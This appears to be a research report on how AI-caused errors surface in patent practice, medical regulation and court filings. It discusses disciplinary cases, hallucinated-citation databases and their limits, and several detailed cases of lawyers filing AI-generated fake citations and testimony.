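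Mitchell had filed the chart with a court, not the patent office, but OED can discipline practitioners for what they do elsewhere, and it did so long before chatbots. According to the USPTO, in 2013 it reprimanded a lawyer named Hicks and put him on probation for a year, partly because he had told a federal appeals court that two judges had found his pre-suit investigation sufficient when neither ultimately had.

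Matos and Mitchell both received a public reprimand, although Matos cited three invented cases and denied drafting with AI, while Mitchell submitted 46 invented quotations and admitted using it. Similar errors occurred in a Delaware patent suit, *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, where the plaintiff's lawyer himself told the court that his use of generative AI had put multiple errors into a joint claim construction brief. Judge Choe-Groves ordered him to show cause why she should not sanction him.

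### What the patent office could notice that courts cannot

Most patent applications have no opponent, so until the office grants a patent, the examiner may be the only outsider who reads the application closely. The great majority of applications never reach a court. Because examiners have scientific or technical training, they could notice errors that a judge would probably miss, such as a description of a reaction that cannot work or a claim that an earlier invention had a feature it lacks.

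They would still miss a lot. Examiners do not repeat experiments, so a plausible but invented measurement can pass. US applicants may also describe examples that nobody has carried out, as long as they do not present them as real results. If a chatbot makes up the yield of a chemical process, the examiner may have only the verb tense to tell whether the applicant is reporting a result or predicting one.

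Neither Matos's case nor Mitchell's involved a false technical statement in an application. The office came closest to finding an AI error unprompted in *Hamlett*, where the board found four more bad authorities, but it was looking because the opponent had already complained.

The office has been much better at finding fraud in its own filing data. In October 2022 OED wrote to a practitioner, Jie Yang, about applications filed under her signature that claimed the lower fees reserved for very small applicants. There were more of them than the office's rules allow. Yang learned from the letter that someone had been entering her signature on thousands of documents. Two years later the office terminated about 3,100 applications, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Says Order Terminating More than 3,000 Applications for Fraudulent Signatures* (2024).

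The USPTO now has a Patent Fraud Mitigation Unit that looks for people acting in applications without authority. In 2026 the office reported that it had terminated more than 3,800 applications for rule violations since October 2024. That total probably includes the 3,100 that bore Yang's signature, in which case a single scheme accounts for most of the terminations. Another order, in April 2026, ended proceedings in more than 400 applications.

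Software can find this kind of fraud by counting how often a signature appears or how many applications claim a discount. A hallucinated sentence in one application leaves no such pattern. Software can still catch false quotations by comparing them with their source, and the office holds the text of every US patent and the correspondence behind it. Those records were enough to disprove all 46 of Mitchell's false quotations, but Mitchell had filed them in Pennsylvania rather than with the office.

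## What medical boards can and do learn about AI errors

Physicians use AI widely, but medical boards have published almost nothing about AI errors. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, an August 2026 talk by a lawyer at the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), cites a national survey in which 81% of physicians reported using AI, more than double the 2023 rate. FSMB supports the boards but does not license or discipline anyone, and the lawyer was giving personal views.

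Unlike the patent office, a medical board usually has no record of a doctor's work until it opens a case, so it depends on other people to notice that something went wrong.

### How a medical board case starts

A board can open a case after a complaint from a patient, a relative or a colleague. In one case from the North Carolina Medical Board's *Adverse Actions Report March-April 2026* (2026), a staff nurse reported that a physician was acting erratically and might be drunk. Hospitals must report a physician if they restrict the physician's privileges (permission to treat patients there) for more than 30 days over competence or conduct. Insurers must report payments they make to settle malpractice claims against physicians.

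Boards also act on each other's decisions. The Maryland Board of Physicians reprimanded a physician because California's board had disciplined the same person in March 2026. As with lawyers, this creates another public record without a new investigation.

In most cases about treatment, the board must prove that the physician departed from the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent physician in the same field would have done in the same situation. Boards usually ask another physician to review the records and give an opinion. In California, a state investigation unit gathers the evidence and the attorney general's office handles the formal case, according to the Medical Board of California's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

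One ordinary mistake is often not enough for discipline. California law, for example, requires gross negligence or repeated negligent acts. Mondaq's *Professional misconduct Health Care Complaints Commission v Tan* describes the test in New South Wales, where a tribunal found that a doctor's care was significantly below the standard expected of someone with equivalent training and experience. The tribunal also faulted his record-keeping. The case did not involve AI, but an investigator looking into poor treatment could similarly find an AI error in the notes.

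Someone suing for malpractice has to prove that a mistake injured the patient, but a medical board generally does not. The board's reviewer does have to decide whether a careful physician would have caught the mistake, which is harder than deciding whether a court case exists. A board could therefore accept that an AI system made an error and still close the case.

Many investigations end without action for other reasons. The GMC, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, reports that its case examiners considered 679 cases in 2025, closed 309 (46%) with no further action, and sent 184 to a tribunal. Some American boards seldom impose serious penalties for anything. *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen ranked Georgia's board next to last in the country for serious discipline.

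### Disciplinary cases involving AI

Keyword searches of the web and news coverage turned up no decision from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia that disciplined a physician over an AI error. Those searches did not cover the boards' own databases of orders, so there may be cases that no journalist reported.

AI errors could be hard to find even in public disciplinary records. Recent entries in the Maryland Board of Physicians' public list give the penalty, such as a reprimand, but not the reason. North Carolina's reports briefly state the cause of each action, but an entry about a missed diagnosis might not mention the software the physician used.

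The clearest medical case comes from the Netherlands. *Arts krijgt waarschuwing van tuchtcollege voor onzorgvuldig AI-gebruik* (Van den Elsen, 2026) describes a physician who worked in 2024 as a freelance medical adviser to a personal injury company. The company complained that her reports contained medical errors and that she had misused AI. A disciplinary tribunal in Amsterdam examined ten anonymised files and found a pattern of factual errors, careless accounts of medical documents and poorly supported conclusions.

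The physician admitted using what the tribunal called "OpenAI" to turn notes into prose, explain medical terms and edit long passages. She sometimes used it to combine summaries into a first draft of a patient's medical history, and she did not always check the output properly. The tribunal gave her a warning, the mildest penalty available. It also found that she had broken medical confidentiality by entering patient information. It criticised the company for giving too little guidance to someone who had been a medical adviser for only four months when she started there, but held that she was still responsible for her own work. The company is suing her for €380,000, with a hearing due on December 8, 2026.

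This case is closer to the legal ones than to ordinary medical care, because the physician was writing reports for a business client that had a financial reason to check them against the medical files. It is also unclear how many of the errors came from the software, since someone so new to the work could have made many of them without it.

A sceptical reader also exposed errors by two Australian physiotherapists. According to the Australian Physiotherapy Association's *AI and accountability in physiotherapy*, they had used AI tools to help draft reports for a woman who wanted to increase her $202,000 disability support package. The reports described her as living in a rural area, when she lived in suburban Perth, and the physiotherapists could not adequately explain some of their conclusions. The tribunal, which was deciding on her benefits and not on the physiotherapists' licences, rejected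 her request partly for those reasons.

*Registrar nearly loses trainee position over use of AI*, from Avant, an Australian insurer that defends doctors, describes a third case, in which AI use was discovered by accident. A trainee had uploaded a referral letter to the wrong patient's record and asked the practice manager how to correct it. The practice then learned that the trainee had been using an AI note-taking tool without checking that this was allowed, and had polished draft letters with ChatGPT. The employer dealt with the matter itself.

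### An error in a patient's notes

AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the physician's notes. Ontario's auditor general looked at 20 of them. Toronto Life's *AI tools used in Ontario doctors offices are hallucinating inaccurate patient details* reports that 12 produced false information, such as the wrong names for prescribed drugs, and 17 missed important details about patients' mental health.

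Falk, a critic of the audit quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that it covered tools from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The audit's headline figures are counts of programs, so they don't measure how many notes contain errors or how many errors physicians fail to correct. Even a low rate of uncorrected errors could affect many patients. By Falk's figures, 28% of Canadian physicians use AI scribes, and three-quarters of those physicians use them daily.

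Suppose a woman tells her family physician she takes hydroxyzine for itching, and the scribe writes "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure. The physician skims the draft at the end of a long day and signs it. A week later the clinic's system deletes the recording. Two months after that, the woman goes into hospital with pneumonia, and a doctor there copies hydralazine from her notes into her orders. She takes three doses, feels faint, falls and breaks her wrist. A pharmacist then spots the wrong drug and cancels it.

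The hospital reviews the fall confidentially, reminds its doctors to confirm drug lists with patients, and asks the family physician to correct the notes. The AI error goes unrecognized because the hospital has no reason to suspect a scribe, and the family physician, who knows about the scribe, may never hear about the fall.

The woman could still complain to the medical board, but probably about the hospital doctor. If an investigator obtained the original note, it would show the wrong drug name above a physician's signature, which looks like an ordinary typing mistake.

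Doctors Manitoba's *AI scribe reminder* mentions a reported case in which an AI scribe added a symptom that the patient had denied having. The CMPA, which defends Canadian physicians, warns that a patient injured because of an unreviewed entry could complain to the hospital or the regulator, or sue. But the patient first has to connect the injury to the entry.

### Why so few errors become cases

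The lack of an opponent is probably the most important difference from law. In both the Dutch and the physiotherapy cases, someone not on the author's side had a reason to question the reports. The next person to read a patient's notes is usually another clinician, who wants to rely on them. Patients know what they said at a visit and can often read the notes online, but a patient who finds a mistake may just ask the clinic to fix it.

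Privacy prevents researchers and journalists from checking medical notes the way they can check court filings. It explains less of what medical boards miss, because a board can get the notes once it has opened a case.

Harm to patients often has several possible causes, which mainly reduces the number of complaints. The woman in the example might blame her fall on the pneumonia. Diagnostic tools make the problem worse because they can fail without producing any false text. The Ontario regulator, CPSO, notes that AI can help detect subtle lesions during a colonoscopy. If the software fails to highlight a lesion and the physician also misses it, there is no false sentence to look up later. A cancer diagnosis the following year could also mean that the tumour grew quickly.

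Confidential hospital reviews probably keep boards from learning about some errors. State laws generally protect these reviews so that staff will speak openly. Hospitals must report certain restrictions on physicians, but not much milder responses such as correcting a note or retraining a physician. The Australian trainee's case fits this explanation, since it never went beyond the employer.

Even a board that investigates may not learn of the AI's part in an error if nobody documented it. *Case studies*, from Australia's health regulator Ahpra, describes a practitioner who dictates findings to a tool such as ChatGPT and pastes the tidied version into the clinical notes. Unless the practitioner records using the tool, the text looks like any other note.

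A California law requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI writes messages containing their clinical information, as the Medical Board of California explains. But it exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, so a patient may not be told that AI was used even if the reviewer missed an error. Boards may also fail to notice AI's role in the complaints they receive. The FSMB lawyer asked them whether their current intake process would recognise an AI-related complaint.

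There may also be few published cases because physicians catch most AI errors before they matter, which the lack of cases cannot rule out. Or cases may still be on their way, since the Dutch warning came about two years after the work it concerned. If delay is the main reason, the number of published cases should rise substantially over the next few years, but it could stay low even as physicians use AI more if the main reason is that nobody notices or documents the errors.

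### Other records of medical AI errors

Three other American systems collect information about medical errors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs one for medical devices, which can include software.

| System | What triggers a report or claim | Who can see it | Where AI could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Practitioner Data Bank | A malpractice payment for a named practitioner, a board penalty or a long hospital restriction | Mainly hospitals and licensing boards | The written description, if the reporter mentions AI |
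| Malpractice claims | A patient or family seeks compensation | Anyone can read most court papers, but many settlements are confidential | Medical records, software logs and testimony |
| FDA device reports | A death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions | The public, with some details removed | The device's name and the description of the event |

The Data Bank is a federal database that lets hospitals and boards check a practitioner's history. Its reports classify malpractice payments by what allegedly went wrong, such as a failure to diagnose. Researchers can download a public version, but it omits the written descriptions, so they cannot use it to count cases involving AI. The Data Bank also leaves out payments made only on behalf of a hospital or company. If the hospital in the example settled with the woman in its own name, the Data Bank would receive no malpractice report.

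According to the FSMB lawyer, the federation is working with several state boards to test an AI tool that drafts Data Bank reports about their orders. In the same talk, the lawyer advised boards that use AI for regulatory work to have a person check every fact and citation.

A malpractice claim could reveal much more, because the patient's lawyers can demand documents and question the physician under oath. But they still need a reason to ask about AI, and *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, Healthcare Dive, 2026) reports that scribes can make mistakes that are hard to detect. Claims also take years, and a settlement can end one before any court describes what happened. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) draws largely on cases about older kinds of software, because there were few court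 decisions about injuries from AI when it was written.

FDA reports identify the product but often do not establish whether its AI was at fault. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. The reviewers judged that 108 (25%) might be related to the AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

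The reports also seem to capture faults in devices better than mistakes in using them. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 safety events involving devices with machine learning, reported between 2015 and October 2021. Only 7% were problems with how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to harm someone. These cases would interest a medical board most, because it judges what the physician did.

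Both studies mostly concern older, specialised devices, not the language models behind today's scribes. Software that only drafts notes generally falls outside the FDA's definition of a medical device, and physicians' offices do not have to file device reports, so the hydralazine error would probably be missing from this system too.

### The Federation's guidance and workgroup

*Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which FSMB adopted in April 2024, holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any harm, on the grounds that boards regulate physicians and not their tools. The more closely a tool's work resembles the practice of medicine, the more closely boards should scrutinise the physician who relies on it.

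Under the guidance, a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a medical reason. Following it without such a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who rejects a recommendation should write down why. Some systems are too complex for anyone to explain step by step, but the physician should still offer a reasonable interpretation of the output and explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care.

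Physicians must also review any records that AI drafts. Boards can already charge a physician who leaves an AI scribe's error uncorrected with keeping inadequate records, which was the basis for 6% of all board discipline from 2015 to 2019. In February 2026, California's board voted to support, if amended, a bill that would make physicians responsible for their medical documents and bar anyone else from changing their notes.

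If physicians followed the guidance, their records would show when AI had influenced a patient's care. But FSMB cannot enforce it, and a physician who documents relying on AI creates evidence that a complainant could use. The guidance also calls for tools that boards can audit to judge whether it was reasonable to trust a particular output, but boards have little power to make developers build such tools.

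Without such records, a board could end up like California's bar regulator in the Ardestani case, able to discipline the licence holder without learning whether AI caused the error. The FSMB lawyer suggested keeping a record of what the tool produced and what the human changed. In the example, that record would have shown "hydralazine" in the scribe's draft, but proving it wrong would still have required the recording or the patient's account.

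Few boards have made much progress on any of this. The FSMB lawyer's talk includes a review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards, which found that 24 had put AI on their agendas since 2023. Most of the boards were only becoming aware of the issue, and a handful had started pilots or bought AI tools.

On May 19, 2026, FSMB announced a workgroup to write a report and recommendations or model guidelines for the boards. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation* (FSMB, 2026) says the workgroup will concentrate on AI tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Utah is already testing, over its medical board's objections, a tool that renews prescriptions.

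The workgroup will review research on safety, look for gaps in regulation and identify good practice on documentation and on telling patients about AI. It is due to report to FSMB's member boards in April 2027, according to a timeline in the FSMB lawyer's talk. Its announced tasks do not include counting the AI errors in the boards' own complaints and orders.

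## What the case records contain and leave out

No official body in the United States keeps a list of AI errors in court filings. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* blames this lack of data for judges' uneven responses, and proposes that Congress make the federal courts' Administrative Office report AI-related sanctions and fee awards. For now, even judges rely on private counts. According to Vaquill, when the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh in February 2026, it cited a count of 239 US cases in which lawyers had submitted AI hallucinations. That count came from Damien Charlotin's database.

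The legal publishers Lexis and Westlaw also keep counts, because they attach a warning to any opinion that discusses suspect citations. In early June 2026, the librarian at UNC Law Library compared the number of US opinions carrying each publisher's warning with Charlotin's total.

| Compiler | Federal cases | State cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
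| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are within about 12% of each other, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. Westlaw tells readers that AI tools "likely" generated the citations, while Lexis calls them only "unverifiable".

### Charlotin's database

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 after realising how little data there was on hallucinations in law. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court information is easier to get.

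For a case to qualify, a court or tribunal must have discussed AI use, "whether established or merely alleged", in more than a passing reference. It must also have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not supposed to be enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, and calls this a "judgment call". He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in a filing, and the database excludes errors that no judge wrote about.

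Each entry gives the case, court, date, type of party, AI tool, outcome and any monetary penalty. Charlotin also sorts the false material by what is wrong with it (fabricated, falsely quoted, misrepresented or outdated) and by what it is, such as case law, legislation or an exhibit. Some entries also describe what happened. Anyone can download the list as a spreadsheet.

Readers supply some of the cases. In 50 consecutive entries for rulings dated January 9 to 23, 2026, Charlotin credits outside sources for ten, including Jesse Schaefer for nine. If Schaefer stopped contributing, the count could fall even if AI systems failed just as often.

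### How fast the count has grown

The database held 149 cases in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026. Of those, 1,390 (about 60%) are rulings from 2026. In October, Vaquill counted 2,184 cases in the spreadsheet, 1,492 of them American. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 already recorded for 2026.

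Within 2026, however, the number of cases has fallen. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by November 23, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter.

The most recent figures are always too low, because rulings take time to reach Charlotin. When his database held 912 cases, it listed 39 rulings from November 5 to 14, 2025. By the time it held 1,352, he had added four more from that period, all from Canada or New Zealand, and removed or redated one. If the third quarter of 2026 also gained about 10%, it would reach roughly 414, still below the second quarter. The decline up to September therefore looks real, but much of the apparent steep drop since then may disappear as more rulings reach him.

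Even a real decline in recorded cases would show only that judges were writing fewer rulings about fake citations. The number of fake citations might not have fallen, since a judge who has already seen many may ignore the next one without comment.

### Missing details about the AI tool

In most entries, nobody outside the case can tell which AI system produced the error. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries, or 20%, name a tool, while 321 list it as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". In an earlier check, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found a named tool in 34 of 114 US lawyer cases, or 30%, based on the orders behind cases in the October 2025 version.

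Charlotin seems to use "Unidentified" when someone admitted using AI, or a court found that they had, without naming the product. "Implied" seems to mean that the AI use was inferred. If so, more than half of the US lawyer entries are cases of suspected AI use.

The database has no columns for the model version, the prompt or the settings, such as whether a chatbot could search the web. Three of the 50 entries from January 2026 name a tool, and only one gives a version. In that case, a self-represented plaintiff gave the court a "Legal Analysis Report" produced with ChatGPT-4o.

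Judges seldom need such details, because a lawyer's duty when signing a brief is the same whatever software wrote it. The Divisional Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, an English judgment, dealt with "actual or suspected" AI use together. One of the lawyers denied using AI to find her fictitious cases. The law firm Linklaters reports that the court thought she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and lied about it. Either would have justified contempt proceedings, so the judges did not have to decide which was true.

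Case records often name a tool because somebody offered it as an explanation. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin case that did not exist. The judge accepted that the mistake came from relying on Bloomberg Law, a research service, and refused to impose sanctions. Charlotin lists Bloomberg Law as the AI tool, although his description of the case mentions no AI feature. A lawyer may be more willing to name a respected research service than a free chatbot, so the named tools are not a fair sample of the tools lawyers use.

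Product names are also vague. "ChatGPT" in the tool field could mean any of the models whose hallucination rates differed widely in the Princeton experiments.

Some filers may not know that they used AI. The entry for *Choksi v IPS*, an English case, names Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated summary above ordinary search results. ICLR's *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not* describes a former solicitor, Bandla, who cited about 25 nonexistent cases in his appeal against being struck off. He denied misusing AI and said he had run a standard Google search. Such a denial could be honest even if the citations came from an AI summary.

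### Suspicions, warnings and duplicates

Pfefferkorn's sample gives a rough idea of how many entries are miscoded. She removed three of her initial 117 entries, two because the filer was self-represented and one because it was a duplicate. That is an error rate of under 3%, though she did not check for lawyers whom Charlotin had wrongly labelled as self-represented. Uncertainty about whether an entry involves AI, or even contains a confirmed hallucination, is a bigger problem.

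Some entries do not appear to meet Charlotin's rule. In *Warfield v. W.N. Morehouse Truck Line*, the company accused its opponent of citing nonexistent cases, but the judge only noted the accusation and dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, PelAIkan, a citation checker that Charlotin developed, found at least two hallucinations in the plaintiff's brief. That finding may well be correct, but the court did not determine whether the brief contained any.

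*Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual* shows how a case can change after it seems settled. An insurer's lawyers blamed false citations on typing mistakes and poor eyesight, an explanation the judge called "simply not credible". The court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that the errors had a human source. Charlotin added this to the description but kept the entry, with "Implied" in the tool field, so anyone counting rows in the downloaded spreadsheet would count it as an AI case. The database also lists *Matter of Matos*, which appears to be New York's censure of the trademark lawyer who denied drafting with AI.

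Another tracker went further and attributed a case to AI when the court had not decided whether AI was involved. In *State v. Smith* (December 2026), a Nebraska lawyer admitted that two cases cited in her criminal appeal brief did not exist, but said nobody had used generative AI to write that section. The state supreme court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without determining where the cases came from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 documented incidents and listed generative AI as the system involved.

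Readers also mistake the database for a list of punishments. In May 2025 Willison described it as cases in which a lawyer "was caught in the act and (usually) disciplined for it". But Vaquill found that Charlotin had marked only 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries as involving a professional sanction. The 50 January entries have an even milder mix of outcomes:

- 20 list only a warning.
- Nine list no outcome, which could mean either that nothing happened or that the information is missing.
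- Four list an order to show cause, so the result was still to come.
- Five list a fine or an order to pay costs.

The other 12 had various outcomes, including struck filings and two referrals to bar regulators. If Congress required reports only of sanctions and fee awards, as Bloomberg Government proposes, the official total would omit most cases like these.

The penalty column is hard to add up. *Kheir v. Titan Team* is listed with an order to pay costs and a penalty of $1, which looks like a placeholder for an unknown amount. The $28,000 listed for *Lewis v. Eagle County* combines a $3,000 fine with $25,000 in costs. Vaquill's median of $3,000 excludes the $1 entries but still mixes fines with fees. Penalties can also change on review. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, a court reversed all the sanctions against a lawyer and then reinstated two of them on other grounds.

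A row does not always stand for one error. Charlotin marks some later rulings in the same lawsuit with "(2)", while a single row covers both *Hodges v. Meridian Waste* and *Rieske v. AFS*. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including a family lawyer with four in 30 days. Case names can also change. One version lists the Sethi and Rounds asylum case as *Lnu v. Bondi*, with a show-cause order as its outcome, but the later sanctions order is named *Lnu v. Blanche*.

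### Matthew Lee's UK tracker

Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom. He knew of two or three cases in February 2025. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* reports a total of 76 on September 3, 2026, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports 100 on October 28.

Lee includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, as well as related incidents involving false citations. He warns that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI, and that his total is of "research entries, not necessarily unique judgments". He describes new cases one by one and quotes the judges, so a reader can see whether AI use was a finding, an admission or only a possibility.

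Employment tribunals account for 24 of Lee's entries, the First-tier Tribunal for 21, the High Court for 17 and the Upper Tribunal for 16. Lee provisionally classifies 64 entries under people without lawyers and 18 under lawyers and their firms. The other 18 are mixed, unclear or of some other kind. Responsibility is much clearer in Charlotin's US data, where only about 20 of 1,492 entries name neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant.

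The two compilers also classify self-represented lawyers differently. Lee counts them as people without lawyers, while Charlotin put an Israeli lawyer who sued the airline Ryanair on his own behalf under "Lawyer". Comparing the share of lawyers in the two lists would therefore be misleading, even if both lists were complete.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to make a victim's statement as "tear-jerking" as possible. A list of hallucinated authorities could easily leave that case out, because the complaint was about how the officer prepared evidence, not about a false citation. Lee added 24 entries in the eight weeks to late October,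 almost as many as the Bureau found for the whole year. The difference probably reflects scope and search methods more than disagreement about the facts.

### What the counts can support

The records are good evidence that a particular kind of failure happens. Vaquill found roughly 30 to 40 US lawyer entries that name products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel and Lexis. A single well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that a product never produces a false citation. Researchers can also use the rulings to study how judges respond to the errors they write about, and to establish a minimum count of such rulings in a given court or year.

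The case records cannot be used to work out how often AI use leads to an error, because nobody has counted AI-assisted filings. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered", and Social Science Space (2026) suggested that the 719 cases then in the database could be "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation. But American litigation as a whole is the wrong comparison, because many filings involve no AI.

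The same gap makes comparisons between tools unreliable. About 57 of the US lawyer entries mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude, a ratio of roughly four to one. Those numbers would make ChatGPT look safer if lawyers used it ten times as often as Claude for legal research, but less safe if they used it only twice as often. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in her sample were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, which is also hard to interpret. Small firms may check their work less, but they may also file more of the papers that courts scrutinise.

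Charlotin attributes the falling numbers mainly to better AI models and tools. This is plausible, but the database cannot confirm it, because the numbers would also fall if users became more careful or if judges stopped writing about fake citations. To tell these explanations apart using court records, a researcher would need to know which model each filer used and what the filer did to check the output, but most entries do not even name the product.

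## What went wrong in the recorded cases

Most entries in Charlotin's database do not name the AI tool, but some court records describe the prompts, drafts and checks behind an AI error. The failures in those records include a chatbot that made up law when asked for it and a lawyer who suspected a problem but said nothing.

### Research that returned invented law

In *Lexos v. Overstock*, Sandeep Seth, a Texas lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, gave the court the wording of one of his prompts. Lexos was suing the retailer Overstock over patents on changing the look of a website's cursor. Lexos's technical expert had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony. Seth had to write the brief defending the expert.

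Judge Julie Robinson of the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026), in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.*, described how Seth used ChatGPT. After writing a first draft in June 2025, he used it to find appeals court decisions "consistent with the facts of the case". For the second draft, he told it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request, "with caselaw support". He thought this would give the best chance of finding relevant cases, but he did not check the results.

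Robinson listed eleven errors, only one of which involved a nonexistent case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*. Its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that she had handled. Most of the other errors involved real decisions with invented quotations or misstated holdings. The brief cited *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* to show that courts may admit an expert's opinion based on a partly wrong definition, but the appeals court in that case had approved excluding such an opinion. It also cited *AVM v. Intel* as a reason to admit flawed testimony, although the judge had excluded both experts.

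Seth's second prompt assumed that the law was on his side. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper about AI for people without lawyers, warns that a model may build its answer on a user's mistaken legal premise. Something similar may have happened to Seth despite his experience. Robinson noted that the false authorities were unusually strong and closely matched his argument. When she removed them, only three case citations remained in the brief.

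### Edits that added citations

David Bernstein, a senior associate at the law firm Buchalter, represented a client in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* that had defeated the other side's counterclaims and wanted its legal fees immediately, not at the end of the case. According to Buchalter's *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel* (2025), Bernstein researched the question on Westlaw and then pasted parts of his draft into Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He told it to improve the writing, which was all he wanted from it, and pasted the result back without reviewing it. The new text included two citations he had not put there, both supporting immediate payment.

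Judge Michael Simon called one case "totally fake" and the other "almost real", because its name belonged to a state case and not a federal one, according to ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*. Law360's *Buchalter Won't Be Sanctioned For 'Hallucinated' AI Citations* (2025) reports that Simon declined to sanction anyone because he was satisfied with the firm's remedial steps. Buchalter had offered to write off its fees for the brief, give $5,000 to the Campaign for Equal Justice and reimburse the other side for any costs the fake cases had caused.

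Bernstein might have ignored a warning to verify AI research, because he did not think he was using AI for research. An ordinary word processor's compare feature would have shown him the new citations in the second draft.

Buchalter also pointed to two similar cases. In *Dastou v. Holmes*, a Massachusetts lawyer said she had used ChatGPT to check spelling, grammar and formatting, and had not known it changed anything else. In *Vita Law Offices v. Lockridge Grindal Nauen*, a lawyer asked Copilot for edits and got false quotations. The firm chose these examples to argue for leniency, and a lawyer caught with fake citations has a reason to say they came from an editing tool. The three accounts make this kind of failure plausible, but they don't show how common it is.

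### Invented witnesses

Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico defence lawyer, filed a brief in a murder appeal that included testimony from people who did not exist. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that the state's supreme court held him in contempt. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) names the four invented witnesses, two of them police officers. The brief also attributed false testimony to three other people, including a claim by Danny Stanton that the defendant had threatened him. It misrepresented two of the court's own decisions as well.

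Aarons told the judges that he had "assumed" ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof summary of proceedings" (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*). He had not compared the summary with the trial transcript. The court fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board.

At least some of the false testimony could have hurt Aarons's own client, since evidence that a defendant made threats usually helps the prosecution. Testimony is also harder to check than a case citation, which anyone can look up in a free database. Checking testimony requires the trial record, much as checking Mitchell's false quotations required the patent's file. The New Mexico court did not select its order for publication in the state's official reports, so a researcher who searched only those would miss it.

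### Errors from a paid legal product

Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer, used CoCounsel, the AI tool in Westlaw, to draft an appeal for a client the court had appointed him to represent. A member of his staff uploaded documents from the trial court, CoCounsel produced a first draft, and Howe spent six hours adding to it. The Sixth Circuit judges explained in *United States v. Farris* (2026) that the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", first made them suspicious.

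They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld the increase. Howe admitted that AI had produced these errors and that he had not checked the draft properly. The judges removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent their opinion to the Kentucky bar. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

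Many legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a legal database, then gives the text it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. This should reduce citations to nonexistent cases, but the model can still misquote a real case or get its meaning wrong. Howe's errors fit that pattern, because all the authorities he cited were real.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for leading legal research tools sold in 2024. They counted answers that were wrong or cited a source that did not support them, so the figures are not rates of invented cases. The Sixth Circuit cited the study when it warned lawyers about tools from "trusted legal technology providers". But Howe's office bought CoCounsel in August 2025, so the study does not show how often his version made errors.

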